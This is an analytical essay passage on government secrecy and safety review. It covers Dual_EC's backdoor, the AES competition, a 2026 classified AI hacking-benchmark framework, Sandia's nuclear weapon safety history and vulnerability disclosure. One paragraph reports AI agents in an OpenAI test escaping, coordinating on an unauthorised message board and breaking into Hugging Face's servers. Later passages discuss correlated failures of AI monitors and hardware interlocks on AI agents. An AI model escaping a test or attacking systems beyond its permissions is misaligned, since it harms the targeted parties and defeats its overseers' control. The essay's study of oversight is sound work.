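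Dual_EC uses an elliptic curve, a curve with a rule for adding two of its points to get a third. Adding a point *Q* to itself until there are *s* copies gives the point *sQ*. This is quick even when *s* is enormous, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from *Q* and *sQ* to *s*. The standard specified two points, *P* and *Q*. If *s* is the state and *x*( ) means a point's horizontal coordinate, the generator calculates:

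output = *x*(*sQ*)

next state *s*′ = *x*(*sP*)

*P* and *Q* look unrelated. But suppose that the person who chose them picked *Q* and a secret number *d*, and then set *P* = *dQ*. When this person sees an output, they can work out the point *sQ* from its horizontal coordinate and multiply it by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

The horizontal coordinate of *sP* is the next state, *s*′. For example, if *d* is 3 and *s* is 5, the output comes from 5*Q*. Tripling that point gives 15*Q*, which is the same as 5*P*. The attacker never learns *s* but has *s*′ and can predict everything that follows.

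Every horizontal coordinate belongs to two points, one above the other, but the attacker can use either, because both give the same next state when multiplied by *d*. The attack is slightly harder because the generator removes 16 of the coordinate's 256 bits before releasing it. The attacker has to try up to 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and see which one correctly predicts the next output, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

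Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described this attack in a short talk at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They had tested it with points they chose themselves, and 32 bytes of output were enough to find the state. They did not accuse the NSA of knowing *d* for the official points, and they could not have proved it, because nobody can calculate *d* from *P* and *Q* in practice. Only the people who had chosen the official points could settle the matter, and the standard did not say how they had chosen them.

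Dual_EC stayed in the standard for years after this warning, although it was slow and its output was not perfectly random. RSA Security made it the default generator in a widely used software kit. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the company $10 million under a contract that included making Dual_EC the default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

In September 2013 newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, about a secret programme to weaken commercial encryption. The New York Times linked the programme to Dual_EC. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the generator. It dropped Dual_EC from a draft of the standard in April 2014 and from the final version in June 2015. The evidence that the NSA knew *d* is strong but circumstantial, because nobody has published the value.

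Other people could also exploit the design. In 2015 the network equipment company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers worked out that in 2012 intruders had replaced the *Q* in Juniper's version of Dual_EC with a different point, which would have let them decrypt traffic.

NIST asked a group of outside experts, including Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, to review how it had let this happen. In 2014 the reviewers urged NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice for itself and reject it when necessary. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA.

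Outsiders could read the design, so they spotted the danger about a year after NIST published the standard. But they couldn't find out where the points had come from, and the suspicion remained unresolved for the next six years.

### The open competition for AES

NIST had already used a more open method to replace DES. In 1997 it invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a new standard cipher. Entrants had to publish their complete designs and the reasons behind them, and rivals then tried to break one another's work. NIST accepted 15 entries in 1998. Shortly after Deutsche Telekom presented its cipher at the first conference, other cryptographers there found an attack on it.

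In October 2000, NIST chose a cipher by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen from the five finalists it had named in 1999. The cipher became the Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES. The NSA advised NIST on the finalists, but nobody had to rely on the NSA's judgment of the result. In 2003 the government approved AES for information up to Top Secret.

The competition took almost four years, compared with five weeks for the Skipjack panel. But it produced a cipher that the government trusted to protect its own secrets, which is good evidence that a public standard can be strong without a secret agency judging it.

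### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark for testing how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

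The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its unreleased model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The aim is to help organisations such as hospitals, banks and power companies fix weaknesses before criminals have similar tools. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

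It is unclear how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit filed to obtain the framework, describes an order the Commerce Department sent Anthropic on 12 June. Within 90 minutes, the public had lost access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. The department used export control powers in a way it never had before, and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. After this episode, a company may not feel free to decline a request from the same government.

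The voluntary review also leaves gaps. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that a company could refuse to take part, or that 30 days could be too short to find the dangers. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) says the framework covers certain models whose code the developers keep private. If it leaves out open-weight models, which have trailed closed ones in hacking by about half a year, similar skills could reach the public unreviewed some months later.

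The NSA breaks into foreign computers, so it also has its own uses for a model that hacks well. The order calls for limits on how the government may use models during the early access period, but the public does not know what those limits are or whether the NSA may use the models for its own operations.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework on time. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmark and threshold are classified, but that officials said in August the framework was not. They kept it private anyway, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Axios quoted an official who said the government would not share a document with everyone merely because it was unclassified.

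Protect Democracy requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records with certain exceptions. It sued four agencies on 1 September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that the group received 132 pages about two weeks later, but officials had blacked out nearly everything except a few names. The two sides then reached an agreement on the request, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

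On 30 October the government refused to release the records and listed what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, and 28 are messages to AI companies naming trusted partners for a covered model. The earliest message dates from 25 June, so officials were choosing who would get early access more than a month before they finished the rules.

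The government cites Exemption 1, which protects national security information, as one ground for withholding the framework. This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because the exemption applies only to properly classified records. Part of the framework may have been classified all along, or officials may have classified it later, which the rules allow with senior approval. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims.

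### CAISI stops publishing

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, might have provided a more public assessment. It belongs to NIST, which has decades of experience with open standards, but the order gives NIST only a consulting role. In 2026 CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two former officials who said that the White House had recently brought the centre, CAISI, closer and that a White House office had begun informally supervising its staff. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

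Both outcomes are possible, but the centre is in a poor position to resist pressure. It has no permanent director. One lost the job within days, and the next resigned within months. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The public never had a firm right to the centre's reports. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency, so the centre could stop publishing without breaking the agreements.

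### The case for secrecy and the critics' replies

The order does not explain why the benchmark is secret, but there are good reasons for secrecy. Realistic hacking tests may include working attacks or weaknesses that software companies have not yet fixed. If the NSA based some tests on its own methods, publishing them would alert the countries it spies on to those methods. Future models might also learn the answers if published tests ended up in their training data. A developer who knew the exact threshold could adjust a model to score just below it.

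Those reasons apply less well to the framework. Protect Democracy asked for the procedure, the terms of participation, the legal basis and the names of the trusted partners, not for the test questions or the threshold. Knowing that a company must submit a model 30 days in advance does not help anyone hack. The government has a better argument for hiding the partners' names, which it says come from confidential customer lists. A list of companies with early access would also help anyone hoping to steal a model.

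A coalition of groups from the left and right has called for the AI review framework to be published. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) writes that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview of the framework, which gave big companies an advantage. A small developer cannot prepare for a review without knowing what it involves.

The secrecy may also slow safety research. In July 2026, AI models escaped from an internal test at OpenAI and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August. The same day, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research released their own analysis of about 1,300 records of the AI agents' activity. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

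Protect Democracy argues that researchers working on this problem cannot know whether the government tests for it. They may waste months repeating a test that the NSA already has, or wrongly assume that the NSA has covered it. The government could reduce both risks by telling researchers which kinds of behaviour it tests, without giving them the test questions.

The NSA sets the standard and also decides which models meet it, so nobody outside has the standing to catch its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres as separate assessors, which would keep the benchmark secret. These centres are private nonprofits that work mainly for the government and already have secure buildings and cleared experts. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on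 money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

This would probably catch some technical errors. It would do less to counter the NSA's own interests, because the centres depend on the Pentagon for work and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. The NSA sponsors one of the candidates, a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, where the Skipjack panel met. Assessors would also need a broad enough assignment, or they could, like the panel, correctly answer too narrow a question.

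### How Britain publishes its tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, publishes many of its results, including its estimate of how many months open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking.

Epoch AI reached a broadly similar estimate using a different open-weight model, so readers can compare two published results. The public cannot check the NSA's assessments this way because the benchmark and threshold are classified.

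An estimate like the institute's would not help a criminal break into a network, so a government can publish useful results without publishing its tests. But the institute is only a partial model for the NSA's new role, because it does not decide which companies get early access and it depends on developers to supply their models. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain might have to wait longer to test the most capable models.

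### Limits of the comparison with cryptography

The Skipjack panel's experience applies directly to the new benchmark. The benchmark measures hacking, so a model can fall below the threshold and still invent facts in an intelligence report or misidentify a target. Officials who hear that a model has passed the NSA's review could make the same mistake as someone who heard that the experts had approved Clipper.

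Dual_EC is a weaker parallel because it was part of the software people relied on, so a hidden flaw could expose their messages directly. A benchmark only measures models. If it is wrong, a dangerous model may be released too soon or a harmless one too late, but nobody gains a secret way into the model. There is also no public evidence that the NSA has manipulated its AI tests. The agency could benefit from setting the threshold too low, because it would then get more models to examine, but this is only a possible motive.

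Publishing test questions can spoil them, so secrecy is also easier to justify for a test than for a cipher like AES, which publication did not weaken. An open competition like the one for AES could still help to choose testing methods, with new secret questions for each model. It would be too slow to judge the models, because the AES competition took years and companies release new models every few weeks or months.

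Finally, outsiders can check a cipher more conclusively than a model. Blaze's forged block either passed or failed, and anyone with the same card could repeat the experiment. A model's hacking ability depends on its tools, its instructions and how much money the testers spend, so two careful teams can reach different results. After a model's release, outsiders can look for skills that the NSA may have missed, but they cannot tell whether the agency made a mistake, because they know neither its threshold nor its verdict on the model.

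## Nuclear weapon safety research done inside secrecy

By 1972, engineers in the US nuclear weapons programme had worked out how to stop a bomb from causing a nuclear explosion in a plane crash or fire. They did this work in secret, and American weapons still follow their principles. But until 1990 the Air Force kept older weapons without these protections on bombers ready to take off at short notice.

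Most of these engineers worked at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, which designs the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, such as switches and firing circuits. Two other laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, design the nuclear explosives. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, funded all three laboratories until 1975, and its successors became part of the Department of Energy. The armed forces decided what each weapon had to do and kept most of the finished weapons.

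### One-point safety

A typical nuclear weapon contains plutonium surrounded by ordinary high explosive. When the weapon is used, an electrical circuit sets off the explosive at several points almost at once, and the blast squeezes the plutonium evenly until it explodes.

In early weapons, the nuclear material stayed outside the explosive until the crew needed it. Sealed weapons, with the plutonium permanently inside, began to replace these in 1957. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, explains that an accident with a sealed weapon could spread deadly plutonium. At about the same time, the Air Force began keeping loaded bombers on alert around the clock (Stevens, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, 2001). Stevens ran Sandia's first nuclear safety department, and his history is the fullest insider account of what followed.

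A crash might set off a nuclear weapon's conventional explosive at one point. The blast would then normally scatter the plutonium before much of a nuclear reaction could take place. A weapon is "one-point safe" if a detonation at any single point in its explosive has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT. The design of the nuclear parts must ensure this without an added safety device.

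The words "any single point" matter. Stevens describes a case in which the chance of a nuclear yield was about 1 in 1,000 if the explosive went off at one particular point. An accident was unlikely to strike exactly there, so an optimist could multiply two small numbers:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Stevens distrusted this calculation because it hid the uncertainty in each estimate. The definition the Pentagon adopted in 1968 required designers to meet the limit even at the worst point.

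### The Walske criteria

One-point safety does not help if stray electricity triggers the firing circuit, because the explosive then goes off at every point, just as it would in war. In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon committee that worked with the Atomic Energy Commission, set limits for this danger too. Ullrich (2017), in *Turning Point*, reproduces them. Until someone sends the signal that prepares a bomb for use, the chance that faulty components cause a nuclear explosion must be no more than:

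- one in a billion over the bomb's lifetime in normal conditions
- one in a million per accident in abnormal conditions.

Normal conditions, such as storage and routine flights, are those the bomb should survive in full working order. In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or fire, engineers no longer expect the bomb to work reliably, but it still must not explode.

Earlier requirements had often set a limit of "one in a million" without specifying whether it applied per weapon, per year or to the whole arsenal. If it applied per weapon, an arsenal of 10,000 would have a 1 in 100 chance of an accidental explosion. Under Walske's limit for normal conditions, the chance would be 1 in 100,000.

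Nobody could confirm such small probabilities by testing alone. By the 3/*n* rule for tests without a failure, engineers would have to burn three million bombs without a nuclear explosion to show that a fire had less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing one. So they needed a design whose safety depended on a few simple parts that they could study thoroughly.

### How a bomb survives a fire

Sandia set up its safety department in 1968. Stan Spray led a group there that burned, crushed and baked weapon components to see how they failed. Fibreglass circuit boards, which normally block electricity, could char and start to conduct it. Solder could melt and reconnect a broken circuit. Nobody could therefore predict where current would go in a burning bomb, and it might bypass an extra switch if the switch was an ordinary one.

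The design that Sandia developed by 1972 avoids the need to predict most of this. Suppose that a bomber catches fire on a runway with a bomb on board:

1. Damaged wiring in the aircraft sends random currents towards the bomb. A barrier around the parts that fire the detonators keeps these currents out. The only way in is through small openings for the real arming and firing signals.
2. Tough switches called strong links block the openings. One closes only when it receives a specific coded signal from the crew. The other responds only to the motion of a weapon in flight. Random currents are very unlikely to match the code, and a parked aircraft does not move like a falling bomb.
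3. As the fire gets hotter, it could eventually destroy the strong links. But the bomb also contains a weak link, a part that it cannot explode without, such as the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators. Engineers design the weak link to fail permanently at a lower temperature than the strong links, and place it close to them so that it heats up too. By the time the strong links fail, the bomb can no longer fire its detonators.

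The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reports that tests and analysis gave engineers confidence that a single strong link would fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 accidents. Two links therefore meet Walske's one-in-a-million limit, but only if they fail independently. If one fire in 10,000 disabled both links and nothing else stopped the explosion, the risk would be about 100 times the limit. The weak link is so important because extreme heat is an obvious way for both strong links to fail together.

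Strong and weak links cannot stop a crash from setting off the high explosive and spreading plutonium. Sandia and Los Alamos recommended a less sensitive explosive in 1972 to address this danger. Conventional explosive can detonate in an impact at about 100 miles per hour, while insensitive explosive needs more than 1,200. But insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so weapons that use it have to be heavier or less powerful.

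### Warnings and accidents

Outsiders with access to classified information had worried about accidents for years. In 1958 Fred Iklé and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, studied the risk of an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion. Albert Madansky, the team's statistician, argued that the risk was not necessarily negligible just because no such explosion had happened yet, and that the risk would grow as the Air Force handled more weapons. The team recommended requiring at least two people to arm a weapon and putting combination locks on warheads.

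In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground. The physicist Sidney Drell later said that a single switch, which stayed in its "off" position, had prevented a full nuclear explosion. A Sandia engineer, Charlie Burks, recalled more than 30 incidents in which such switches had operated by accident. A Sandia supervisor, Parker Jones, also concluded in a 1969 memo that one simple switch had averted a catastrophe, but the public could not read the memo until 2013.

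In January 1966 a B-52 collided with the tanker refuelling it over Palomares in Spain. The high explosive in two of its four bombs went off when they hit the ground, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. Two years later another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American base in Greenland. The explosive in all four of its bombs detonated and spread plutonium. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion. After Thule the Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air on alert, but it kept others loaded on the ground.

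Sandia National Laboratories counts these three accidents and a 1964 bomber fire in Indiana as the four that led to changes in weapon safety. But Stevens remembers no particular concern among Sandia's weapon designers at the time of the fire. In 1967 Tom Brumleve, a Sandia engineer, complained in a paper called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety" that far more staff worked on reliability than on safety. Managers feared the paper would damage the laboratory, so they withdrew it and kept one copy in a permanent file. Stevens thought the paper unfair to Sandia, but he credits Brumleve with starting a serious debate there.

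### The Fowler letter

Bob Peurifoy became head of weapon development at Sandia in 1973 and read the known accident reports, which frightened him. He had not known about many of the accidents because he had lacked access to the records. He required Sandia's new safety system in every new design and proposed adding it to older bombs.

In February 1974, Sandia's senior managers heard the proposal to modify old bombs and were indifferent or opposed. Some objected that the changes would suggest Sandia had made mistakes. Others argued that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research.

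Glenn Fowler, the vice president above Peurifoy, then put their concerns in a letter to Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission's military division. The letter, dated 15 November 1974, has the subject line "Safety of Aircraft Delivered Nuclear Weapons Now in Stockpile". Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* includes a copy.

Fowler proposed a ten-year programme to retire or modify seven types of weapon and replace four others with new ones. Until then, he wanted the Secretary of Defense to know about the risks, and he wanted the older weapons kept on alert only for missions that national security absolutely required.

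Graves and Don Cotter, the Pentagon's senior official for nuclear weapons, came to Sandia to see parts that Spray's group had burned. According to Stevens, both men were furious. Cotter had been a Sandia engineer himself and had championed earlier safety devices, so his anger did not come from ignorance of the subject. The official response was a series of studies. Stevens calls this mostly a delaying tactic, although he praises the technical quality of the main study, in which the Pentagon and the civilian agency rated the safety of the whole arsenal.

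Sandia kept making its case in briefings, and by 1990 about 5,000 people had heard it, many of them Sandia employees. New bombs with strong and weak links began entering service in 1977, but the military did not start modifying old ones until 1984. A programme to modify one widely used bomb stopped a year later when the money ran out.

The Air Force sometimes weakened even the new protections. One of the first bombs with the new system, the B61-5, had to work with the ageing F-4 fighter, which could not send the required signal in flight. So ground crews were to set a switch that bypassed one of the two safety devices, and leave it set while the aircraft stood on alert. In December 1977 Sandia objected that faulty F-4 wiring had already operated a safety device in a bomb. The Department of Energy approved the arrangement and told Sandia to stop replying directly to headquarters about such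 rules.

The armed forces had some reason to distrust safety devices. In the 1960s, a safety mechanism that Livermore had added to a submarine warhead left the Navy with almost no confidence that the warhead would work. Livermore spent four years trying to repair it before the Navy had to replace the warheads. Cost also mattered. The White House budget office estimated that modifying the two most common Air Force bombs would cost $360 million.

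### What ended the delay

By the late 1980s, the worst remaining problem was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert. Gordon Moe, a former White House adviser, led a review for the Department of Energy in 1988 and warned that the potential for a nuclear weapon accident was still unacceptably high. In early 1989 Sandia's president sent a letter about the danger, but to avoid offending the department he addressed it to a lower-ranking official than his staff had proposed, and he got no reply.

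Progress began in April 1989, when Senator John Glenn stopped at Sandia during a trip to New Mexico to campaign for a colleague, and Peurifoy briefed him. Glenn then told the new energy secretary, James Watkins, who had not known about the problem. That summer Watkins and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney received a briefing, but another study followed and the missiles stayed on alert.

The directors of the three laboratories told Congress in the spring of 1990 that they were concerned. On 25 May, *The Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had decided to keep the missiles on alert. In June, more than 15 years after Fowler's letter, Cheney temporarily took them off alert. That month the House Armed Services Committee also appointed three physicists to investigate nuclear weapon safety: Drell; John Foster, who had run Livermore; and Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate.

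Cheney made the removal permanent in December, shortly before the physicists published their report, so the report cannot have caused the original decision. Stevens also rejects the idea that the laboratory directors forced the decision, and credits persistence, luck and a leak to the press. According to a tribute to Peurifoy from Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019), removing the last weapons he considered unsafe took briefings for more than 5,000 people, two high-level reviews and one journalist's exposé.

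The physicists had access to classified information and put their assessments of individual weapons in a secret section of their report. The rest was public, and Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) also released an extract, *Nuclear Warhead Safety*. Stevens calls the report the first broad account of the safety process that the public could easily read. The report largely vindicated the Sandia engineers. At the start of 1990, only 52% of the weapons in the arsenal had the new electrical protections and 25% had insensitive explosive.

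The three men also reported that some warheads were more dangerous than designers had believed, which outsiders could not have discovered. More powerful computers had allowed the laboratories to simulate explosions in three dimensions rather than two, and the results showed that the older models were inadequate. The physicists wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that a disputed weapon had to be proved safe before deployment. They also proposed new bodies to check the designers' work.

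Even with a safer warhead design known, the Navy had to decide how much military power to give up for it. In 1983 it had chosen conventional explosive for its new Trident submarine warhead. Switching to the safer, insensitive kind would have meant less powerful warheads, a range about 10% shorter, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight. The physicists called for an urgent review, but the Navy kept the conventional explosive.

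Removing old weapons also became easier as the Cold War ended. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1995) said that retirements had helped resolve most of the panel's concerns. Publicity in 1990 may have been so effective partly because the military needed the SRAM-A less by then.

### Why coded locks came sooner

Work on another safety measure went much faster. By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe. American law required the weapons to stay in American custody, but members of Congress who visited the bases that December doubted that the arrangements would stop an ally from using one without permission.

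Harold Agnew of Los Alamos travelled with them as an adviser. Earlier that year, Cotter and another Sandia engineer had shown him a switch that closed only after receiving a coded series of pulses. Their colleague Don Wilkes had invented it, and it suited weapons such as demolition charges, which have no flight for a sensor to detect. Agnew realised that the switch could also serve as a lock, so that an ally without the code could not set off the weapon it held.

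Stevens writes that kits with the first locks were available to Air Force missile units in 1961. On 6 June 1962, 18 months after the visit, President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO. The project received $23 million in additional funding.

The armed forces resisted these locks too. They insisted on calling the locks "permissive action links" instead of "prescribed action links", and some officers resented them for years. Early batteries sometimes ran down and left weapons locked. Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, refused locks for almost 20 years. In 1990 the Navy's submarine crews could still physically launch their missiles without a code from outside.

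The locks in Europe had unusual advantages, so Kennedy's order does not show that safety devices usually spread quickly. The locks solved a problem that mattered to Congress and a new president, whereas Sandia's changes to old bombs mainly protected against accidents that might never happen. The switch also existed before the visitors noticed the problem.

Officials studied and adopted the locks in secret. Cleared members of Congress had seen the problem firsthand and had the power to demand a solution, so the public did not have to hear about it.

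### Whether secrecy caused the delay

Secrecy did little to stop the Sandia engineers from finding the answer. They had numerical limits to meet, money for experiments, and real components that they could burn in a laboratory without waiting for another plane crash. The three physicists who examined the programme praised one urgent repair to nuclear artillery shells as evidence that the system could act quickly. Much of the resistance came from people who had seen Sandia's evidence and disagreed about costs or readiness.

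Secrecy hid some of the evidence that might have made the work seem more urgent. Peurifoy could not see many of the accident records until he was promoted, and he later learned that the armed services had stopped telling him about new accidents. In 1957 the Secretary of Defense told the public that an accidental nuclear explosion was virtually impossible, and few outsiders could challenge him without the records.

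Secrecy also made it easier to keep the dispute away from people who could settle it. When Sandia's staff tried to include the SRAM-A in the 1989 annual safety report to the president, officers working for the Pentagon and the Department of Energy resisted. The Pentagon official responsible for nuclear weapons then demanded numerical estimates of the risk, although the Department of Energy thought the old hardware was too unpredictable for that. The resulting study confirmed in July 1990 that the missile was not safe enough, but Cheney had already taken it off alert.

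Secrecy therefore harmed the research much less than it harmed the decisions that should have followed. Full publicity was not always necessary, as the locks show. But Sandia's engineers spent years briefing people who either lacked the authority to remove the weapons or had reasons to keep them. Those who pressed the case also suffered for it. Stevens believes that Moe's persistence angered his company's military customers, and Moe left the firm.

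### Which conditions hold for alignment

An accidental nuclear explosion is an unmistakable failure that everyone involved wanted to prevent, and alignment researchers have no agreed equivalent. If a language model summarises ten reports and leaves out a doubtful one, analysts may disagree about whether it made a mistake. The model can also give a reasonable answer based on false intelligence. Even with Walske's numbers, the House Armed Services Committee's panel saw no clear answer to the question "How safe is safe enough?"

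Some military AI failures are easier to define. For example, an agency could set a limit on how often an AI agent sends a weapon a command that no authorised person approved. Engineers could then borrow the idea of a strong link and put a separate device between the agent and the weapon. This simple device would pass on a command only after a person entered a code, and engineers could test it without predicting everything the model might do. But the device would not help when a person approves bad advice, as commanders nearly did with the false report about the Chinese ship.

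Multiplying small probabilities is also harder to justify for AI. Suppose two monitoring programs each miss 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests. Together they would miss 1 in a million only if their mistakes were independent. But two monitors trained on similar data may both overlook the same unusual request, just as a hot enough fire could destroy both strong links.

Sandia's engineers could also study the same bomb designs for decades, whereas the Pentagon replaced most of its classified uses of Claude within months. Evidence about one model may therefore be out of date before officials act on it. Frequent replacement does mean that an unsafe model need not stay in service for 16 years, but this helps only if the next model is safer, which the agency cannot know without testing it.

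The companies that build military AI depend on the Pentagon as a customer, much as the weapons laboratories did. After the government's dispute with Anthropic, other suppliers may hesitate to write a safety warning like Fowler's letter. They may also have less evidence to put in one, because a developer that cannot see the military's prompts may not know which failures to reproduce. Sandia could burn its own components to see how they failed.

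## Deliberate routes for moving knowledge across the boundary

Governments sometimes move knowledge across the secrecy boundary on purpose by publishing selected secrets, bringing in outside scientists as advisers, or paying for open research on a problem they need to solve in secret. An agency that wanted public alignment researchers to help with its classified AI could use any of these routes, although each takes time and loses some information.

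### The Smyth Report

In 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, asked the physicist Henry Smyth to write an account of it that the government could publish after using the bomb. The public would want an explanation, and thousands of scientists would need to know what they could safely talk about.

Groves's advisers wrote rules for what Smyth could include. Each fact had to help readers understand the project or be useful to scientists. It also had to meet at least one of these conditions:

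- Competent scientists already knew it, or could deduce it from public knowledge and the news that the bomb worked.
- It had no real bearing on making bombs.
- Fifteen scientists in a good college laboratory could discover it within a year.

The last condition measured a secret's value by how long others would take to rediscover it. An agency could apply the same test to AI failures and release any that a university team could soon find in an open-weight model.

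The Army published the Smyth Report on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves's foreword warned that anyone who disclosed more without permission could face prosecution, so the report also set the limit on what scientists could say publicly.

Smyth wrote a great deal about physics, but little about chemistry and engineering, and nothing about how explosives compressed the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb. The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz has argued that this led the public to give physicists too much credit for the bomb. For the second edition, Groves also cut a sentence about a problem that had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors from working. The Soviet translation included that sentence, so the translators had evidently compared the two editions.

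### The release of fusion research

Fusion powers hydrogen bombs, and physicists hope to control it to generate electricity. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all studied controlled fusion in secret in the early 1950s. In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, described Soviet fusion experiments in a lecture at Harwell, Britain's atomic research laboratory. His audience learned that the Soviets had tried similar ideas and met similar problems, so Western secrecy was protecting very little.

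American and British officials released nearly all of their controlled fusion research in time for a United Nations conference in September 1958, more than two years after the lecture. They withheld work close to weapon design, and parts of laser fusion research stayed secret for decades.

The release let scientists check surprising results. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported unusually high temperatures in a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that holds hot gas in a magnetic field. Western physicists were sceptical, so a British team took a laser to Moscow in 1969, measured the temperature and confirmed the claim. By 1970 Princeton had rebuilt its main fusion machine as a tokamak.

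### Deciding whether to disclose software flaws

The NSA and other agencies look for "zero-day" flaws, which a program's maker does not yet know about. They can either use a flaw to break into foreign computers or tell the maker about it, who can then fix it for everyone. Agencies make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Its charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

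An agency that finds a flaw reports it to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other agencies with a stake in whether to disclose it, including the Commerce Department and the CIA. They have five working days to object to the reporting agency's recommendation. If the agencies cannot agree, a board of their representatives votes. When the board chooses disclosure, it aims to inform the maker within about a week. Each year it reconsiders the flaws it withholds.

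The board weighs how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do and how likely someone else is to find the flaw. It asks whether the maker can fix the problem and whether users will install the fix. It also considers what intelligence agencies and police would lose by disclosure, and the effects on companies and foreign relations. Some flaws do not go through this review, such as those an agency bought under a contract that forbids disclosure.

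The public knows few of the results. According to the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. About a quarter of these (ten) had stayed secret at first and were disclosed when agencies reconsidered cases from earlier years. The intelligence agencies do not record whether companies fixed the flaws.

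These figures do not show what share of flaws the government disclosed. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that Congress receives a classified report with the number of flaws submitted for review and the number that agencies excluded from it. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its own review, but did not say how long it had used them first. Fortune (2016) reported that Jason Healey, a cybersecurity researcher, estimated with only moderate confidence that the NSA was holding dozens of flaws, rather than the hundreds he had expected.

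Keeping even one flaw secret can do serious harm. The Washington Post reported that the NSA used a Windows flaw for more than five years and told Microsoft about it after learning that someone had stolen the NSA's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry malware used the flaw to lock computers that still lacked the fix, including many in British hospitals.

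AI weakens the case for keeping flaws secret, because other people can find them faster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance each month that someone else finds a particular flaw. The chance that they find it within a year is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. If AI raises the monthly chance to 10%, the yearly chance becomes 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the disclosure process must change to handle the number of flaws AI will find.

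In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for sharing and fixing flaws that AI discovers (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought that the government had promised too much but that the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

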